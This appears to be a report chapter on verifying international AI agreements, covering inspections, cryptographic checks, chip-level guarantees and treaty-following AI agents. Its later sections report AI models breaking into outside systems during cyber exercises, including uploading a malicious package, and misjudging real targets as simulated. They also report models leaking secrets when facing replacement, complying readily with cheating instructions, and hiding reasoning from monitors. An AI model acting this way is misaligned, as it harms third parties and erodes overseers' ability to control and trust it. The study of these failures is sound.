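Information that proves a state is complying with an agreement can also expose its secrets and weaknesses, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. Letting inspectors in makes a state's promises easier to believe, but a team that checks a data centre for forbidden training might also learn how a company designs its models or which computers the armed forces depend on.

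*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of proving compliance without giving away secrets. On this account, a state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by giving it enough access, but few do because that access would also expose secrets.

### Enough openness, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm in secret while state A watches. If A catches B, the deal ends, and A may attack or build up its own forces. A deal therefore has to meet a transparency requirement: A must be likely enough to catch B that cheating isn't worthwhile. Leaving out the discount that both states apply to future gains, B complies when

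[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is how much better off B is with the new weapons than it would be if caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The faster B can arm, the larger the share of attempts A must detect. If *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, A must detect at least 44% of attempts when *λ* is 10%, and about 76% when *λ* is 15%.

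A deal also has to meet a security requirement. What A learns must not help it so much that it would rather attack or out-arm B than keep the deal. Suppose A will keep the deal as long as monitoring improves its prospects in a conflict by no more than 5 units. These illustrative numbers show how the two requirements can clash:

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | A's gain if few other secrets are nearby | A's gain if many are nearby |
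|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 50% | 2 | 8 |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 90% | 4 | 20 |

If the minimum detection rate is 44%, either kind of visit works where there are few other secrets to protect. Where there are many, no option works, because satellites fall short of that rate and visits would reveal too many of the secrets.

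In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. A would see B arming as soon as it would without a deal, and both would save money in the meantime. This is the theoretical case for technology that narrows what an inspection reveals. But it assumes that enough access will always expose cheating, which is plausible for a missile factory and less so for a small group of researchers working on algorithms. Frequent false alarms would also make a deal harder, since an innocent state might be punished anyway.

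### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Office guarded him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide.

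The recordings make this the most direct evidence for the theory. Still, Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, which gave him a second reason to resist permanent inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let countries expand their armies quickly. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them for itself. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and if inspectors revealed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

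The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in the talks that led to their 1987 missile treaty. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production site and a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones. This round succeeded partly because of the technology and partly because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which made the same openness seem less dangerous.

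The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the stakes were high. But this figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They compare 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more beyond what they came to check when the technology is widely used.

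| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections are tolerable | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: a "dead zone" |

A nuclear plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, but inspecting satellites would reveal more, because by the 1980s both superpowers relied on them for many military tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978 and 1979. During the talks, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon,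 and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the same system might plan deliveries or air strikes, and telling which could require access to its inner workings. They suggest that states agree to limit how they use AI rather than what their AI can do. States could check compliance with a ban on AI attacks on power grids, for example, by monitoring the grids, without inspecting a rival's computers. The drawback is that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

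The study's conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. The study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, as most military AI does. Only five of its cases fall in the dead zone. It also considers military uses of AI, whereas agreements to slow a race to superintelligence would concern large-scale training. Training at that scale depends on specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike algorithms. But counting chips does not show what they are computing. To learn that without exposing everything else, states would need something like the missile sensor for computer work.

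### How to confirm a fact without revealing the work

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint of a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches. Harack and colleagues combine such fingerprints with a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. Suppose two states agree not to train AI on certain biological data:

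1. Trusted hardware in state A's data centre makes fingerprints of the code, data and models as A's chips use them. State B receives only the fingerprints.
2. State A sends the originals, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there check that the originals match the fingerprints, so A cannot substitute a harmless set of files.
4. They run a test that looks for the forbidden data.
5. State B receives the result, which can be a single word, "pass" or "fail".

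State B's test can stay secret too, so that A can't prepare for the exact questions. Baker and colleagues note that A can protect itself by approving in advance what the test may do and how much information it may reveal.

A related method, confidential computing, uses security features inside the chip to run an approved program on encrypted data and sign the result. Some leading AI chips already have versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. A treaty between rivals would be much harder than a pilot between friendly organisations, because the rivals' intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to attack the system.

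A model can also pass a test and still be unsafe, because the result reflects only what the test measures. Fingerprints cover only the work that the trusted hardware monitored, so the other side still needs to know that there are no other data centres.

### What three studies think is possible

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort.

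| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The methods are designed around deliberately difficult assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. If the methods work under these assumptions, they should also work in easier conditions. The weapons row stays weak because weapons move around, and armies are particularly unwilling to let rivals examine them.

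Baker and colleagues consider a narrower range of AI work, only that which uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide verification into four questions: whether the state did the AI work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres did any other large-scale work, and whether it has hidden data centres. A system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest answer to these questions.

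They propose six largely independent ways to answer all four. Three are technical and involve monitoring activity inside the chips, the traffic between them, and signs such as power use. The others are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. These last three could begin soonest because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods could give much firmer answers, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

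Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long individual tools would take to design and put into use:

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their locations | Less than 1 year |
| Remote checks of a chip's rough location | 2–4 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| Secure devices that check or limit what a chip does | 2–5 years |

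Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the figures are not forecasts of when the tools will exist. If governments needed an agreement sooner, they think more physical access could often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost at once. But states would then have to open their data centres before they had good ways to protect what was inside, which is the problem the technology is supposed to solve.

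The three studies agree that verification is possible in principle but mostly not ready for use. They are not independent of each other, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to the study by Harack and colleagues, and Brundage also co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues. Verification will be properly tested only when hostile experts try to break working prototypes.

### Hardware that reports and hardware that refuses

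The last row of the table refers to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These add a secure processor to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The secure processor can record the AI chip's work or restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The guarantees are "flexible" because governments could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

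*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes verification-based agreements, which use these devices only to verify compliance, from ruleset-based agreements, whose rules the devices enforce. To verify a limit on the number of operations in a training run, the device records the total and signs a statement that other states can check. A state can still exceed the limit, but the others will find out and decide what to do. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the device stops the run at the limit.

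Enforcement by hardware removes the delay between a breach and the response, and does not depend on other governments being willing to impose penalties. But it leaves no room for judgement. If the limit turns out to block medical research, a government under a verification-based agreement can explain itself and ask for tolerance, whereas hardware enforcement would stop the work regardless. Because whoever changes the rules would have power over other countries' chips, Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several parties to approve each update, letting updates expire, and keeping a basic set of rules as a fallback that also protects users' rights.

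Under either type of agreement, states would have to register or modify the many AI chips that lack such devices, or wait for them to become obsolete.

### Four reasons to accept the devices

A state that intends to keep its promise might want the device so that its rival believes it. In the trust dilemma where a state loses 20 by holding back alone, it holds back only if it is at least about 72% sure that its rival will do the same. If the devices raise its confidence from 60% to 80%, both states can avoid a race neither wanted. This works only if the rival trusts the device.

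States might also use technology to check compliance because it can protect their secrets. A government that has already accepted some form of checking may prefer a machine that outputs a single word over a team of foreign experts who write reports when they return home. AI companies also want this protection because their models are worth stealing. For this to work, the state that hosts the machine has to trust it.

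Devices could also make inspection cheaper. They can check continuously, so inspectors would need to visit only to confirm that nobody had tampered with the devices. The savings probably matter little to governments, since Coe and Vaynman observe that inspections usually cost very little compared with weapons or war. Fewer visits may matter more to companies that would otherwise have to interrupt their work for inspectors.

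Finally, a state may accept the devices because it cannot buy chips without them. American export controls block harmless uses of chips along with military ones, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use chips could let American companies sell more without giving up the security aims of the controls. Only the seller has to trust such a device, so a buyer's acceptance is poor evidence that it wants restraint. A buyer with no other motive will drop the device once it can make good chips at home.

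The motives can conflict. A device that the United States designs to police its exports is hard to reuse as a neutral instrument for a treaty, because the other side has good reason to see it as an American tool.

### The fear of hidden foreign control

China has already objected to chips on these grounds. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely.

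The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of advanced chips sold abroad. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring the idea. Later that year, Nvidia described optional software that would let customers monitor their own chips, including their location. Because customers choose whether to install it, such software is far less threatening to a foreign government than a feature that American law requires.

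Checking a chip's location is much less intrusive than controlling it. In the method that Scher and Thiergart consider closest to ready, servers in known places send a message to the chip and time the reply. Because signals take time to travel, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The method reveals only a rough area and cannot by itself switch anything off. But even a rough location can be sensitive if the chip belongs to an army, and the buyer has to trust that the chip contains nothing else.

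That trust is hard to earn. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Aarne and Petrie also mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Beijing's fear is therefore reasonable even if nothing is hidden in the H20. But the complaint could also serve to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. A better test of China's motives would be whether it accepted a device it had helped to design.

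States could build such a device in several ways. Harack and colleagues favour placing new checking hardware outside the AI chip, and think this might take as little as several months of focused effort. The hardware would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could make it together or inspect it thoroughly. New features inside AI chips would take years to spread, and might need the cooperation of both Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei.

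Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint design in which engineers from each side have to justify every choice. If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same answer. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor, because the other processor would block it. Using two processors might raise the cost of security from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

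Inspectors would also need to monitor the factories. If they thoroughly test one in every 1,000 devices, chosen at random, they have about a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Testing one in 500 raises this to about 86%. Even then, each government would have to believe that its own experts could recognise a flaw.

### AI and the Biological Weapons Convention

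AI could also help verify agreements on other subjects. On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how the system would work.

The proposal has a clear advantage over a new AI treaty because the ban already exists. Governments would only have to negotiate how to verify compliance. The convention has lacked a formal means of verification since the 1970s, and the Soviet Union's huge secret programme showed that this could allow serious violations.

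The Biological Weapons Convention lacks a verification system partly because inspections could expose secrets. Harack and colleagues explain that offensive and defensive biology are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to look closely at the civilian biotechnology industry and might learn its trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place modern biotechnology in the "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have allowed visits to laboratories, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies. States would object to an AI system that needed the same access for the same reason.

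A system that used only public information would be easier to accept. It could check scientific papers, purchases, satellite images and governments' existing reports against each other for inconsistencies. But it would struggle with rare violations. Suppose that 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are breaking the rules, and that the system flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. It would flag about 104 laboratories, of which only four or five would be guilty. Clearing the rest would still require visits, which the convention gives nobody a routine right to make.

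"Everyone can trust" is also a hard condition to meet. China and Russia would be unlikely to accept accusations from a model that an American company had trained on data they could not see. Scher and Thiergart discuss a possible answer, an AI inspector that both sides have examined and that reports only its conclusion. It could read confidential laboratory records without passing them on, which would ease the trade-off that has held the convention back. But governments would first need a reliable way to show one another that the inspector was honest, and that would depend on favourable advances in AI.

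## Using AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may soon rely on AI agents for logistics, intelligence and cyber operations. Inspectors and chip monitors can show what a state has done with its computers, but they reveal much less about what its AI agents will do when an official gives them an order. *Treaty-Following AI*, by the legal scholars Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes treaty-following agents, which would refuse any order that breached a designated treaty.

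### From following the law to following a treaty

The proposal adapts an earlier idea, law-following AI, from O'Keefe and colleagues. They want AI agents to be loyal to whoever they work for but to refuse to break the law, especially when standing in for government officials. Developers would give agents a strong general disposition to obey the law instead of programming in each law separately.

Maas and Olasunkanmi narrow this to one text, which they call an AI-guiding treaty. The term also covers the institutions around the text, such as a tribunal that interprets it. They see the narrow version partly as a trial, because agents that cannot follow a single treaty written with them in mind could hardly follow all of international law.

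An AI-guiding treaty could look like any other, but because agents can read very long documents, it could also be far more detailed than diplomats are used to. It could name individual data centres or undersea cables, and include rules that apply only if a certain technology appears. But a longer text is harder to negotiate and more likely to contain contradictions.

The treaty would limit which goals the agent accepts and which methods it uses, even if the agent neither respected the law nor feared punishment. By contrast, an agent that only weighed the penalty for getting caught would break the treaty whenever the gain to its state looked larger.

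### How an agent would check an instruction

Suppose states A and B have promised not to attack each other's power grids, or to prepare such an attack. An official in A tells an agent to map B's grid for "contingency planning". Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a procedure for reasoning models, which write out their working before they act. Applied to this order, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent looks for possible conflicts with the treaty, in both the goal and the methods it might use. A map of the grid could help A plan for a regional blackout or for an attack.
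2. It finds the relevant provision and lists the plausible readings. "Preparing" an attack might include any study of weak points, or only steps that give A the means to do damage.
3. If the text doesn't settle the question, the agent consults whatever other sources the treaty allows, such as the tribunal's past rulings, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely each planned action is to breach the treaty, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty tolerates.
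5. It goes ahead, or refuses and suggests a lawful alternative.

With an illustrative risk limit of 10%, the agent might decide like this:

| Planned action | Estimated chance of a breach | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Collect public maps and satellite images | 2% | Go ahead |
| Probe the grid's control systems for weaknesses | 40% | Refuse |
| Leave software inside that could shut down substations | 95% | Refuse |

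The official gets a map that doesn't show how to break in. The words "contingency planning" have little effect on the result, because the agent judges the actions it would take.

A limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. If an agent takes 20 independent actions, each with a 5% chance of being a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 64%. An official could also split up the work, so that one agent lists the substations, another finds out which software they run, and a third collects known flaws in that software. Each task might pass the check, even though together they amount to a plan of attack. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that every agent in such a team might blame the others for the illegal part. A shared record of the whole project would help, provided the official could not avoid it by starting a new project.

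Checking orders against the treaty also takes computing power and time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents save the full analysis for doubtful cases and reuse earlier reasoning for common ones. This makes the agents cheaper to run, but an official who learns what triggers a full analysis can phrase orders to avoid it.

### Why a state might limit its own agents

Even a state that intends to keep a treaty has to worry that its AI agents will break it. An outsider could hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. An agent could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its government doesn't want. Training agents to refuse to break the treaty only partly solves either problem, because an attacker or fault that overrides the government's orders might also override this training.

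The proposal most directly addresses agents that are loyal but lawless, which Maas and Olasunkanmi call "henchmen". A henchman might break a treaty without an order because it judges that the breach would help its government. Other states might assume that the government had ordered the breach, as they might after an AI accident.

Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that A's government is honest. In a given year, a dishonest government would have a 50% chance of breaking into B's grid, while an honest government's agents would have a 10% chance of doing so without orders. If B finds an intrusion, it should raise its estimate that A is dishonest from 20% to about 56%. B would then suspect A even if A were honest, while a dishonest A could still claim that nobody gave the order, which B should consider about 44% likely.

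If treaty-following agents cut the rate of unordered break-ins from 10% to 1%, a break-in would raise B's estimate that A is cheating to about 93%. An honest government would seldom have to explain a break-in, and a dishonest one could much less plausibly deny ordering it. This works only if B knows which agents A is using.

Maas and Olasunkanmi give five reasons why lawless agents make deniable breaches more likely than human officials do:

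- They lack the moral scruples that lead some people to refuse an order.
- They are less likely to leak or blow the whistle, and have less need to worry that their fellow agents will.
- They have little reason to fear personal penalties from abroad, such as frozen assets, travel bans or an international trial.
- They have less reason to fear prosecution or a ruined career at home if the political mood changes.
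- They may be better at hiding what they did and whom they did it for.

The third and fourth reasons are hard to dispute, since an agent has no bank account or career. The second is less certain. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves cite tests in which leading models leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goal. The fifth depends on how well a government controls its records, because an agent's work can leave logs that a private conversation between two officials would not.

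### Experiments on delegated cheating

The first reason has experimental support. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask agents to do and whether the agents comply. In one task, people privately watched die rolls and earned more by reporting higher numbers. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

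| How people reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving a machine exact rules | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without asking for it explicitly. An order to map a grid for "contingency planning" similarly lets an official feel comfortable seeking a breach without naming it. An agent that looks only for openly illegal orders would therefore miss many of the breaches that matter.

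The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and gave them to 975 human agents and to AI models. They later repeated the comparison with a tax evasion task. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Human and AI agents differed more in how readily they obeyed than in how much cheating people asked of them. People did not clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans in the dice task, and asked for only slightly more in the tax task.

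Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings against cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instruction, worked best, while general reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. The researchers consider this discouraging because someone would have to write a separate ban for every task. A treaty already contains some of those bans, but the agent still has to apply them to tasks the drafters did not foresee.

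The stakes were only a few cents, and the participants were not soldiers or spies, who may be more used to obeying orders. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The study is good evidence that agents without specific restraints can be more obedient than people, but it does not show how often a government's agents would breach a treaty.

### Claude models inside real systems

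More recent models have broken into outsiders' computers without anyone intending it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. In each one, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

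The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

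This exposes a weakness that better legal training would not fix, because an agent can know a rule perfectly and still misjudge the facts. If A's agent wrongly concluded that B's grid was a practice copy, it would find no conflict with the treaty in the first step of its check.

Another incident is more encouraging for the proposal, because clear information about what was allowed changed the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated the attack as authorised because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

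The models were reckless in pursuing their assigned tasks, but Anthropic found no other goals and no attempt to hide evidence. They were also running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But an agent whose job is to work online cannot be isolated in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

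Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A rate of 30% is still far too high for an agent that works near a rival's power grid.

The episode also shows how hard it is to prove innocence. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. If a company with complete records of its own model can change its explanation within weeks, a rival government that has seen only the intrusion and received an apology will find it much harder to know what happened.

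### Whether training carries over to new situations

Negotiators cannot foresee every order an official might give, so an agent must also keep to the treaty in cases its training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem in older Claude models. They compared several kinds of extra training, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime.

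| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explained its values | About 3% |
| Examples of advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples looked least like the test, but they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger and produced the best results on a broader audit. Training on test-like cases improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes a fault harder to detect. A state could therefore train an agent that passes every test case in a treaty's annex but breaks the treaty elsewhere.

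Agents may also follow a treaty more faithfully if it explains the purpose of its rules. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study of open models by Chloe Li and colleagues, who found that rules with explanations carried over to new situations better than bare rules. Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harm. For instance, some treated their own deletion as an irreversible action that a safety rule was supposed to prevent. Maas and Olasunkanmi, approaching the question from the legal side, similarly warn that a treaty that lists limits without explaining their purpose would invite agents to look for loopholes. In the grid example, the treaty should both list the forbidden actions and explain that the two states want to protect civilians from blackouts.

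An agent trained to uphold a treaty may not do so reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise much better than others, which is consistent with Lindsey's report. But they tested ethical dilemmas rather than treaty obligations, and no government was pressing the models for a convenient answer.

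Lindsey also warns that people may become less able to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This is a problem for the five-step check because the legal analysis a foreign auditor reads may not contain the real grounds for the agent's decision. Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. In Anthropic's tests, one type of monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

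Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states may not need to know how an agent reasons if they can test it on many cases until both sides accept its decisions. People similarly trust a judge whose rulings are consistent without being able to read the judge's mind. The comparison is weaker if the agent can tell when it is being tested and behave better during tests, a problem Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge.

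### Checking which agents a state uses

A government could show its treaty-following agents to inspectors and use different ones for secret work. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that their proposal creates this problem, and they discuss several ways to deal with it:

- Inspectors could check that the model running in a data centre is identical to the version both sides approved.
- Agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare samples of their legal judgements with those of an approved agent.
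- States could keep looking for hidden data centres.

These methods might work for most of a government's agents. They are much less likely to catch a handful of agents on one secret mission, because running a few agents takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. A team of human hackers could also attack the grid without relying on AI agents that could refuse.

Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors would not have to read every order. Confirming that an agent is the approved version reveals less than reading its instructions, but the checks would have to cover computers inside armed forces and intelligence agencies, where governments least want foreigners to look.

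A new version of an agent might not follow the treaty, even if the old one did. A treaty could require today's agents to make sure that their successors follow it too, but Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that this would mean giving the agents dangerous amounts of access and authority. They also suggest locking approved models against changes, but this would leave a state with ageing agents unless both sides regularly approved new ones.

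### When the words are in dispute

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules of international law for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers later agreements between the parties and their conduct under the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can turn to the records of the negotiations. If those records showed that A and B had considered a ban on reconnaissance and dropped it, A's official would have a better case for probing B's grid.

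AI models can already do much of this work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The judges gave them average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In another experiment, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that chatbots could describe the right method for identifying unwritten international law but had not used it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so skill may soon be a smaller obstacle than bias.

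A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the client. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether. If A wanted to probe B's grid, A's agents might therefore read "preparing" narrowly, while B's agents might regard the same probe as a breach. The parties may tolerate minor differences in interpretation, but this one would not be minor.

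The main proposed answer is to settle more of the treaty's meaning in advance. States can define important terms, agree on special rules of interpretation and create a tribunal with the final word. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, so A and B could ask it whether probing a control system counts as preparing an attack. A ruling would bind both sides' agents to the same reading.

A tribunal would not end a dispute if one of the states involved stopped accepting its authority. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention the World Trade Organization's appeals body, whose rulings became very influential before states turned against it. They also warn that states might leave the treaty if a tribunal's rulings drifted too far from what the parties intended.

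Governments could also try to manipulate the evidence that agents consult. A pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A state could use the same method to spread false accounts of how the parties had applied a treaty. Restricting agents to authenticated records is a good defence if the parties agree on what to include in them.

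### Who answers for a breach

International law does not yet make clear whether a state is responsible for everything its AI agents do. States must already take reasonable care that activities under their control do not harm other states, but an agent could breach a treaty without causing that kind of harm. A sophisticated agent might even exploit this gap by arguing that the treaty does not apply to it because it is neither a party to the treaty nor an official of a party.

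To hold states responsible for their AI agents, Maas and Olasunkanmi turn to the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, even when they exceed their instructions, and of others who act under its direction or control. An AI agent could be covered because it depends completely on its government's computers and the government can switch it off. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject making agents legal persons under international law because that would blur the responsibility of the states behind them.

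The commission's commentary is an obstacle because it requires an act of state to involve some action or omission by a human being. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that "some" sets a low threshold, which a government meets when its officials deploy and instruct an agent. The safest solution is a treaty provision making each party responsible for its agents' conduct, which would also close the loophole that a clever agent could exploit.

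This convincingly answers the legal question, but B would still have to prove that the agent inside its grid belonged to A. A government's power to switch an agent off also does little good if nobody is monitoring it. For example, one of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August.

### Private agents and withdrawal

Companies and individuals cannot sign treaties, so the basic proposal leaves out their agents. A government could exploit this by hiring a private firm to do what its own agents refuse to do. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could require each state to pass laws that bind private agents, hold it responsible for any breach by an agent operating from its territory, or have it use treaty-following agents to police the others. Strict responsibility would give governments a reason to supervise their companies, but it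 would not stop someone from downloading an open model, removing its restraints and running it from a third country.

A state might also decide to withdraw from the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not settle when an AI-guiding treaty should allow this. If A withdraws lawfully, it can remove the treaty from its agents' instructions or replace the agents, and its agents will then map B's grid in as much detail as A wants. Treaty-following agents therefore cannot solve the commitment problem for a state that expects to become much stronger than its rivals.

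Such agents could still make leaving the treaty slower and more visible. If the treaty required six months' notice and A's agents kept refusing forbidden orders until the notice expired, B would have six months to find and repair weaknesses in its grid. A could replace the agents on the first day, but that would itself breach the treaty, and B would find out if its inspectors could still check which agents A was running.

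## Which motives make which agreements possible

What a state wants from an agreement affects how much warning it needs, who else has to join and what would make it leave. For example, six months' warning may be plenty for a state that wants to protect its power grid but far too little for one that fears a rival's superintelligence.

| Motive | Likely parties | Terms sought | Checking needed | What would end the deal |
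|---|---|---|---|---|
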